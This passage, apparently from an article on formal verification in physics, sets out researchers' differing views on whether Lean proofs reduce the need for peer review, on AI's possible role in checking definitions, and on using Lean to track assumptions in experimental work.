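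Researchers disagree about how much to rely on formal checking. Bastounis and colleagues think that papers with a Lean proof need the same peer review as any others, and that trying translations until one compiles is bound to produce mistranslations. Krippendorf and colleagues are more optimistic, expecting AI to take over the mechanical part of reviewing definitions. They also think that a definition becomes more trustworthy as more results build on it. Two of them have a stake in formalization, since Sarra works for a company that develops formalization tools and Tooby-Smith started Physlib.

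They also see more scope for formal methods in experimental work than the review by Grosso and colleagues might suggest. In their view, Lean could eventually track the assumptions that connect a measurement to a quantity in a theory. Even in fields that depend on fitted approximations, it could require researchers to state how large the errors may be and where the approximation applies. Experiments would still be needed to check whether those statements are true of a particular detector.
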